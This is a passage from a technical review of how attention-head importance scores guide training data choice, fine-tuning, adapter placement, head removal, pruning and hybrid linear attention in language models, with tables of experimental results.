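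For $f$, Chen and colleagues used the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. A version based only on where the head attends picked out samples that had less effect, which suggests that what the head writes also matters. They approximated $H$ because the exact matrix is far too large to invert. Scoring the samples took about 12 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 for one with 7 billion.

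The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is false early in training, when induction heads form. So the scores are best treated as a ranking that needs testing, and Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining the models.

### Deleting and duplicating the influential samples

They used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and focused on the part of training when each model's strongest induction head forms. For the smallest model, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999. They ranked every sample from that period, about a million, and selected roughly the top tenth. In one set of runs, they discarded the gradients from these samples. In another, they trained the model on these samples an extra time, in a block inserted just before the period for the smallest model and in the second half of the period for the other three.

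Leaving the samples out delayed the head's formation or weakened the head, while repeating them made it form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive and often looked like rubbish. They included XML files that repeated the same tags line after line, LaTeX, program code, database records and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". They worked better than a stricter control that Chen and colleagues built to test whether any repetition would do. The control samples contained the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and matched the selected ones in source and variety. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to retrain, the top samples often repeated a form instead of exact words, as in a table of months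 and values.

Samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened other induction heads, but their estimated influence on most other heads was about a tenth as large. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads' induction scores rose while others fell, one of them by 0.26. Induction apparently shifted between heads, so in larger models it may be safer to track the group than any single head.

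With or without the influential samples, the head eventually reached a similar score. Influential samples occurred at an even rate throughout the period studied, and the head still strengthened somewhat when 95 per cent of all samples were ignored in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads form once a model has been trained on enough text of almost any kind, and that repetitive text makes them form sooner.

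They then tried to manufacture such text. They gave the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote a small program to generate new examples of each. Adding this synthetic text had the following effect on the induction score by the end of the stretch:

| Model | Without synthetic text | With synthetic text | Gain |
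|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model improved that same model by only 2.6 per cent, so a very small model can find useful text for a larger one. The synthetic text did not noticeably harm general prediction or factual recall. In the smallest model, it worked better than the same amount of natural high-influence text up to 50,000 samples but worse at 100,000, perhaps because the patterns had begun to repeat.

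These are gains in a head score partway through training. The models in the deletion and duplication runs converged, so the gains from synthetic text are probably temporary too.

### Why both results can be right

Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction score, which they call direct causal evidence of a link. Sabry and Belz, however, found that stronger induction heads did not make models better at in-context learning. The studies differ in what they measured and when.

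Chen and colleagues used a version of the token-loss difference, which compares the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. Sabry and Belz used few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations showed that the token-loss difference depends heavily on induction heads and few-shot accuracy much less, at least in models with more than 1 billion parameters. It is therefore unsurprising that a change in induction heads would affect the loss difference but not few-shot accuracy. HAPAX, the training method that discourages copying, supports this because it weakened induction heads and left average few-shot accuracy almost unchanged.

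The timing also matters. Chen and colleagues studied stretches of training that end by step 2,000, whereas a full Pythia run has 143,000 steps. During this early period, one model may already have an induction head while another has yet to form one. Sabry and Belz tested models at the end of training, when all of them had had time to form induction heads. Their models were also mostly larger, although the smallest has about as many parameters as the largest one that Chen and colleagues retrained.

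The two studies also used the extra text differently. Chen and colleagues added samples, and the models also learned about code or mathematics from the natural ones. Sabry and Belz replaced natural text with random tokens that are useful only for copying. This may be why Chen and colleagues found no loss in general performance, while Sabry and Belz found a clear one.

The causal claim by Chen and colleagues needs some caution. Repetitive text could improve a model's predictions late in a document without acting through the induction heads, in which case both scores would rise without one causing the other. They acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. The earlier experiment by Olsson and colleagues is less open to this problem because it built part of the induction circuit into the architecture and left the data unchanged.

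### Predicting when induction heads form

If extra data mainly changes the timing, it helps to know what else does. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with many combinations of batch size (the number of sequences per update) and context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). They took the start of the sharp rise in the best prefix-matching score as the moment of formation. With $B$ for batch size and $C$ for context size, the number of updates before that moment is approximately

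$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens needed for induction heads to form is $N = e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. If the batch size doubles, they form after about 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

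For Pythia's training set-up, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 390 updates. That fits the 160-million-parameter model that Chen and colleagues retrained, whose strongest induction head formed before step 800. But in their 14-million-parameter model, the rise came between steps 1,200 and 2,000. This model is smaller than any Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula, so size may matter for very small models.

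Whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence with some other token after them. Reliability is how often that other token then follows again. If "mag" follows "ich" once, the next "ich" counts towards frequency, and a second "mag" after it counts towards reliability. They trained 60 models on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics, each with a different combination of the two. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

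$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.5 the threshold is about 0.20, and at 0.1 it is about 0.37. Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency, which makes sense because copying helps only if the pattern holds. This may also explain why XML is such good training material, since what follows a tag tends to be the same each time the tag appears in a file.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a different result about context size through theory. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that has to find an item's label in a list of pairs. They proved that training can change the model in only 19 independent ways, however many parameters it has. Experiments showed that three of these are enough for an induction head: each label attends to the item before it, the query attends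 to the matching item's label, and the model outputs that label. When training is confined to these three, they develop in a fixed order, and the total time they take grows with the square of the context length.

In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. The two results need not conflict, because a longer piece of natural text contains more tokens and more repeated pairs for the model to learn from at each update. In the simplified task, a longer list adds more wrong labels to choose from but no extra questions to answer. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar disagreement with another study in this way.

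They also checked whether models that form induction heads earlier end up better. Larger batches made induction heads form sooner, but they lowered the final loss only up to a batch size of 64, after which it rose again. How early induction heads form is therefore a poor optimization target. The result doesn't show that forming them early does harm, because batch size affects much more than induction heads.

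### A head start, or a different way to copy

Another approach is to transfer useful heads from one training stage to the next. *Procedural pretraining* means training a model on abstract sequences, generated by simple rules, before training it on its real task. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested where the benefit lies by transferring only three attention heads to the next stage. Transferring the three with the most concentrated attention preserved the whole benefit, and sometimes worked better than transferring all of the attention weights. Transferring the three with the most diffuse attention worked no better than skipping procedural training. The results cover ten random seeds, but the researchers chose the heads after fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that the heads could have been identified in advance.

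Studies so far have mostly tried to strengthen induction heads, which are easy to score. Function-vector heads would be a more natural target for improving few-shot accuracy, but they would be harder to train for directly because scoring them requires intervening on each head.

A better model need not have more induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate component built for copying. These models copied repeated random sequences more accurately than ordinary ones, yet they had only four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15, because the new component did the copying instead. An objective that rewarded prefix matching in ordinary heads would have favoured the ordinary models, which copied less accurately.

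## Can the scores decide which parts to fine-tune, remove or redesign?

Component scores are easier to use on a trained model than during pre-training. Researchers use them to choose which heads to fine-tune, which to remove and which to redesign so that they need less computation. A fair test compares the chosen components with the same number of randomly chosen ones, because training any half of the heads may work well. In fine-tuning, heads chosen by score have usually beaten random ones, but often by only a few percentage points, and some scores have produced worse results than random choice.

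### Training half of the heads

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that a checker accepts. They score each head by its gradient norm,

$$G(h) = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L} \rVert_2,$$

where $\theta_h$ stands for the head's weights. The gradient is taken with respect to the weights and not the head's output, so the score measures how fast the loss would change if one adjusted the head, rather than what would happen if one removed it.

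If training moves only the heads in a set $S$, and moves them in small steps straight down the gradient, the loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt} = \sum_{h\in S} G(h)^2.$$

Two heads with norms of 3 and 4 lower the loss at a rate of 25, compared with 5 for two heads with norms of 1 and 2. The highest-scoring heads therefore lower the loss faster at first than any other set of the same size. This advantage is not guaranteed to last, but in these experiments 72 to 95 per cent of the original top half were still there hundreds of steps later.

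Shi and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, on following instructions and on basic coding. These are the percentages of correct answers on test problems similar to the training problems:

| Model and task | Before training | Top half of heads | Random half | Bottom half | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 30.9 | 35.3 |
| 1.7B, instructions | 41.7 | 57.3 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 54.6 |
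| 1.7B, coding | 53.7 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 | 61.6 |
| 4B, mathematics | 42.4 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| 4B, instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| 4B, coding | 64.6 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 66.4 |

Each task also had a test from a different source, which makes 12 tests in all. The top half beat the bottom half on all 12 and the random half on nine, with all three losses in the smaller model. The average lead over the random half was 2.8 points, but it falls to 1.7 without the 4B model's result on the unfamiliar coding test. There the model scored 53.0 per cent with the top half and 37.9 with the random half, and the 37.9 was below its score before training. The top-half results had a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 4 points across seeds, so several of the smaller leads could be noise.

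The random half also differs from the top half in that it contains the same share of heads from every layer, whereas the ranking can favour some layers over others. In a separate experiment on instructions, Shi and colleagues picked the top half within each layer. The two Qwen models then scored 52.6 and 57.8 per cent, only 1.0 and 1.5 points more than with random heads. Ranking across the whole model had gained 5.7 and 4.4 points, so most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing layers. Mistral-7B, however, scored higher with heads picked within layers (84.6 per cent) than across them (69.9 per cent), though it had no random half for comparison.

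The scores are also not very specific to a task. Rankings for different tasks had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, almost as high as those between rankings from different samples of the same task. Gradient norm seems to identify heads that respond readily to this kind of training in general.

Training only half of the heads cuts the 4B model's gradient memory from 15.0 GiB to 1.8 GiB, but a random half saves exactly as much. Training the top-scoring half beat full training on nine of the 12 tests, but full training used a lower learning rate, so it is hard to say whether restricting the training helped.

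Shi and colleagues also used the ranking to reduce forgetting, by training different heads for successive tasks. They show that training heads $S$ on task B changes the loss on an earlier task A at a rate of at most $G_A(S)\,G_B(S)$. The best heads to train for B therefore have a large gradient for B and a small one for A, but few heads can meet both conditions when the rankings for different tasks are so similar.

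Training different heads for each task still reduced forgetting. After the 1.7B model had learned mathematics with half of its heads, training the other half on coding lowered its MATH-500 score from 75.6 to 75.2 per cent, while training the same half again lowered it to 67.6. The 4B model, whose heads were divided in a different way, lost about eight points on unfamiliar coding problems after learning instructions with separate heads, and only slightly more when it reused the same heads. Shi and colleagues did not test a random division, so the experiment supports using separate heads more than it supports using the scores to choose them.

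### Choosing where to attach adapters

Most people who fine-tune a large model on a small budget use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W + AB$. Developers usually attach these adapters to every layer, but they could use importance scores to choose the places where adapters help most.

Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, did this for models that take both images and text. They attached a minimal adapter to each head, with $B$ set to zero so that it had no effect, and computed

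$$I(h) = \lVert \nabla_{B^{(h)}}\mathcal{L} \rVert^2.$$

The score is again a gradient norm, measured on the adapter. The researchers then chose 28 of the 112 key-value heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with some preference for heads whose gradients differed from each other. The adapters changed only the value vectors of those heads, and only at image positions, so the model's behaviour on pure text stayed the same.

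The main test asked the model to point to the right place in a screenshot. The four columns are for images of different sizes, from the largest to the smallest:

| Heads that received adapters | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| 28 with the highest scores | 37.4% | 31.0% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| 28 at random | 34.4% | 28.4% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
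| One random head per layer | 34.1% | 27.8% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| 28 that attend to the right region | 32.9% | 26.0% | 20.1% | 16.2% |

The scored heads beat the better random set at every size, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. The test had 581 questions, so the largest lead was 17 questions. Random heads achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement on the largest images.

The last row is in effect an operation score, since it selects heads whose attention matches the region that contains the answer. These heads did worse than both random sets at every size, possibly because heads that already attend to the right region have less to gain from training.

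### When activation patching loses to simpler scores

In *MechSparse*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) tested whether activation patching can choose the sites for adapters. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model a Swahili task in which it had to find the names of people, places and other entities in a sentence and return each one with its type and position in JSON. They then swapped a name in the prompt and scored each component by how much of the original answer's log-probability it restored when patched. Their main version also gives credit to pairs of components in the same layer, because single patches can miss redundant heads.

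The results below are averages over three training runs with a budget of 0.25 per cent of the parameters. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real names the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| How the sites were chosen | F1 for name and type | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activations | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Activation patching | 0.511 | 0.003 |
| Size of weights | 0.496 | 0.057 |
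| Random | 0.433 | 0.034 |
| Squared gradients (Fisher information) | 0.338 | 0.045 |

Patching clearly beat random choice here, but it did worse than a score that took 19 seconds to compute, while patching took about 1.7 GPU-hours. In a single run with a 1 per cent budget and a looser prompt, random sites did slightly better than patching (0.600 against 0.583). On English-to-Swahili translation, all the methods came within 0.3 BLEU of each other, with no reliable differences. Ha Xuan and colleagues conclude that the best score depends on the task.

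They attribute the result for names to what the patching prompts leave out. A component that writes brackets and field names does the same thing whichever name is in the prompt. Restoring its output therefore changes nothing and it scores zero, even though the adapter may need to train it. Measuring activation size would pick up this component because it is active on every prompt.

The evidence for this is mixed. Selection by patching did only slightly better than selection by activation size at finding the names (0.208 against 0.202), a difference well within the variation between runs. It also produced the basic JSON structure more often, in 403 of 600 answers against 384, although one would expect activation size to do better there. Activation size did better on the type labels and positions. The adapters were also coarser than the scores. If any head in a group was selected, the adapter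 covered a projection that the whole group shares, so this is an imprecise test of head-level scores.

The gradient score performed worst, well below random choice, while similar scores did well in Shi's and Luo's studies. The studies differ in almost everything else, including the task, the kind of training and the size of the budget. A gradient score that helps in one setting therefore needs a new test against random choice in another.

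### Why an important part may not be the part to change

An importance score measures what would be lost without a component. Fine-tuning needs to know what could be gained by changing it. Suppose that two heads have adjustable strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, and that the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (w_1-2)^2 + (w_2-1)^2,$$

with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$ at the start. The loss is 1. Removing the first head raises it to 5, and removing the second changes nothing because it is already off. An importance score would rank the first head far above the second.

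But the first head is already at its best setting, so its gradient is zero. The second has a gradient of −2, and training it can bring the loss down to zero. Output times gradient is zero for both heads, because the first has zero gradient and the second has zero output, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in practice in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed. They then used attribution patching to find the 400 most important connections in the fine-tuned model, and added up the scores by layer.

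Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers that changed most were often not the important ones, and Li and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. The internal representations changed most in the last tenth of the layers.

This is weaker evidence about where to train than it may seem. A large change in a late layer can start in a much earlier one, because the residual stream carries it forward. When all layers are trained, the ones that change also may not be the ones that needed to. Training only the important layers would test this directly, but Li and colleagues did not do that. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch when editing facts.

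Importance scores may be more useful for deciding which components to protect during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one kind of task generally made the models worse at the others, and more so when the two tasks shared many important connections. Li and colleagues therefore froze the components that both tasks relied on and trained the rest. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the task not used for fine-tuning was 2 to 84 per cent better than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, freezing any large set of components might also help, because it leaves more of the original model intact. They did not freeze a random set of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on choosing the shared components.

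### Removing heads that get in the way

Some components make a model worse at a task. In *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) split the outputs of language models into the direct contributions of their heads and FFNs, and tested each contribution as a classifier on its own. Some were more accurate than the whole model, some were much worse than chance, and some always gave the same label. Their method, component reweighting, learns from a few labelled examples how much to scale each contribution. With 24 examples, Llama-2-7B was on average 6.0 points more accurate over eight tasks with this method than with the same number of examples in the prompt.

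Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, asked whether it is enough to switch off a few heads. They searched in two stages:

1. Set each head to zero on its own, and measure accuracy on a set of discovery examples.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal helped most, and test every pair and triple of them.

They then took the best set, of at most three heads, and measured its effect on new examples. The models had 576 or 672 heads each. Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by the following numbers of percentage points:

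| Model | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Coding (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

The largest gain took SmolLM3 from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent on arithmetic. Some of the others are small, and the 1.6-point gain on the coding test is only eight problems. The gains were measured on new examples, so they are not just a result of picking the luckiest of several hundred sets. However, they were compared only with the intact model, not with random sets of three heads. Few random sets would be likely to raise accuracy by 13 points, but comparing against them would be informative for gains of one or two points.

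It may seem strange that training would leave such heads in place. Nguyen and colleagues give a possible explanation in a very small model with three attention heads and two tasks. Both tasks share an input $U$. In task A the right answer is $bV$, so $U$ is irrelevant. In task B it is $aU + cW$. The model can give $U$ only one coefficient, $w_0$, for both tasks. Once the model has learned to use $V$ and $W$ correctly, the errors that remain are

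$$R_A = w_0^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0-a)^2.$$

Training on both tasks equally gives the compromise $w_0 = a/2$. If $a = 2$, the coefficient is 1 and each task has an error of 1.

This compromise doesn't determine which head supplies the coefficient, or whether all three share it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the initial weights are small enough, a single head ends up supplying almost all of it. Each head's contribution is roughly a product of four weights, so it grows slowly while they are all small and much faster once they are larger. The first head to speed up can therefore supply almost all of the coefficient before the others have changed much.

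The same happens for $V$ and $W$, and each of the three heads is equally likely to end up carrying each input. The chance that neither $V$ nor $W$ ends up in the same head as $U$ is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$. In that case, removing the head that carries $U$ sets $w_0$ to zero. With $a = 2$, the error on task A falls from 1 to 0, and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4.

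So removing a head can help one task even when training has not failed. Here the model had found the best joint solution, and removing the head made total performance across the two tasks worse. We don't know whether this explains the gains in real models, because the small model has to treat $U$ the same way in both tasks, while a language model can usually tell from the prompt what is being asked. The theory also implies that removing these heads makes the model worse at other tasks, but the experiments report accuracy only on the task for which the heads were chosen.

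The cancellers that Wang found in Pythia models fit the same picture, since one group of them helped with another task.

### Pruning, then retraining

Bansal and colleagues pruned OPT-66B without retraining it. But developers who prune models for release usually score the parts, remove the lowest-scoring ones, and then use distillation, which trains the smaller model to match the original's predictions.

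Nvidia's *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to produce models with 8 and 4 billion parameters. It scored heads, FFN neurons and other parts by the size of their activations on 1,024 text samples. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Meta made the two smallest text models of its Llama 3.2 family by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training with the predictions of larger models. Mistral made its Ministral 3 family by pruning and retraining a 24-billion-parameter model in several steps.

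These results show that starting from a large model saves a great deal of training. They are much weaker evidence that the scores chose the right parts, because retraining can repair a poor choice. In *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), Mittal and colleagues removed 25 to 50 per cent of the filters from image classifiers. After retraining, the networks did as well when the filters had been chosen at random as when they had been chosen by the best scoring methods of the time. Language models may differ, and fully retraining them takes so much computation that a better starting point is useful in itself. But the Nvidia study also found that the ranking of candidate models could change during a short period of retraining, and it recommends choosing between them only after that period. A score that predicts the damage just after pruning therefore only partly predicts how well the final model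 will perform.

### Keeping full attention only where it is needed

Removal is the most drastic way to save on a head. A gentler one is to replace it with something cheaper. In ordinary attention, every token is compared with every earlier one, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, a matrix $S$, and updates it at each token:

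$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t.$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query, and $y_t$ is the output. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, a fixed matrix can't hold every detail of a long document, so linear attention is poor at retrieving exact words from far back. Many recent models combine full and linear attention, usually by using each in different layers.

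In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) decide head by head where to replace full attention. They found that in Qwen3-1.7B only a few heads in a layer contribute much to retrieving a fact from a long text, while neighbouring layers as a whole look much alike. HydraHead keeps full attention in the important heads and uses Gated DeltaNet in the rest, a form of linear attention that can also erase and overwrite what it has stored.

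To find the necessary heads, Tan and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer, such as one number in place of another. Let $m(x)$ be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer on prompt $x$, with slightly less weight on each successive token of the answer. They replace head $h$'s output $O_h$ with its output on the other prompt, $x'$, and compute

$$\text{IE}_h = \frac{m(x) - m\big(x;\, O_h := O_h(x')\big)}{m(x)-m(x')}.$$

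If $m$ is 8 on the original prompt and −8 on the other, and replacing one head's output lowers $m$ from 8 to 4, the head scores $4/16 = 0.25$. The test holds later attention heads at their normal outputs, which prevents self-repair by those heads.

This finds heads that write the answer into the stream directly. A second step uses path patching to find earlier heads that feed them, then the heads that feed those, and so on. For retrieval from long texts, about two rounds were enough. A head's score for an ability is the larger of its two effects, multiplied by the share of subtests in which it has a noticeable effect:

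$$s_h = \max\big(\text{IE}_h^{\text{direct}},\, \text{IE}_h^{\text{feeding}}\big)\cdot \kappa_h.$$

A head with effects of 0.4 and 0.1 that matters in three of four subtests scores $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$. Tan and colleagues rescale the long-context retrieval and general-ability scores to the same range, average them, and keep full attention for as many of the highest-scoring heads as the budget allows.

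The converted model needs more training because the new heads behave differently from those they replace. First each layer learns to reproduce the original layer's output, then the whole model learns to match the original's predictions, and finally it trains on longer texts. The default version uses about 2.3 billion tokens, far fewer than pre-training uses. The outputs of the two kinds of head also differ in scale, so the model normalizes each head's output before combining the results.

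HydraHead kept full attention in one head in eight and matched the long-context performance of a model that kept it in one layer in four. On hard reasoning tasks, it did more than 10 per cent better than layer-by-layer designs. A longer training run with 15 billion tokens improved retrieval at 512,000 tokens by over 69 per cent compared with the original Qwen3-1.7B, but that model was built for much shorter texts and is easy to beat at this length. HydraHead also came close to Qwen3.5-2B, which is a better comparison because it was designed for 256,000 tokens.

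If one head in eight keeps full attention and the rest use linear attention, the computation that grows with the square of the sequence length falls to an eighth. Memory may fall less, because in Qwen3-1.7B two query heads share each set of keys and values, and the model has to store that set if either head keeps full attention. The full model needs about 60 GB to store keys and values for 512,000 tokens at 16-bit precision. With full attention in one query head in eight, it would need between 7.5 and 15 GB, depending on how many of those heads share a set, plus a small fixed amount for the linear heads. The FFNs need as much computation as before.

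Tan and colleagues credit the head selection for the result at one in eight. But the comparison with layer-by-layer designs changes both how the heads were chosen and whether the two kinds of attention work side by side in every layer. A comparison with random heads at the same ratio isolates the value of the scores, because random heads would share the advantage of having both kinds of attention in each layer.

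### The uses compared

| Use | Score | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on half of the heads (Shi and colleagues) | Gradient norm of the head's weights | Random half of each layer | Better on 9 of 12 tests, by 2.8 points on average |
| Adapters in an image-and-text model (Luo and colleagues) | Gradient norm of a small adapter | Two random sets of 28 heads | Better at all four image sizes, by 0.3 to 2.9 points |
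| Adapters for Swahili tasks (Ha Xuan and colleagues) | Activation patching | Random sites | F1 higher by 0.079 with the small budget and lower by 0.017 with the large one; no clear difference in translation |
| Freezing shared components (Li and colleagues) | Attribution patching | Ordinary fine-tuning, with nothing frozen | Less harm to the other task in all nine cases |
| Component reweighting (Chang and colleagues) | Learned scale for each contribution | The same number of examples in the prompt | 6.0 points better on average |
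| Removing up to three heads (Nguyen and colleagues) | Accuracy after removal | Intact model | 1.3 to 13.1 points better on the chosen task |
| Pruning with retraining (Nvidia) | Size of activations | Training from scratch | Up to 40 times fewer training tokens |
| Pruning with retraining, image models (Mittal and colleagues) | Several standard scores | Random filters | No difference after retraining |
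| Linear attention in most heads (Tan and colleagues) | Activation and path patching | Full attention in one layer in four | Equal on long texts with half as much full attention |
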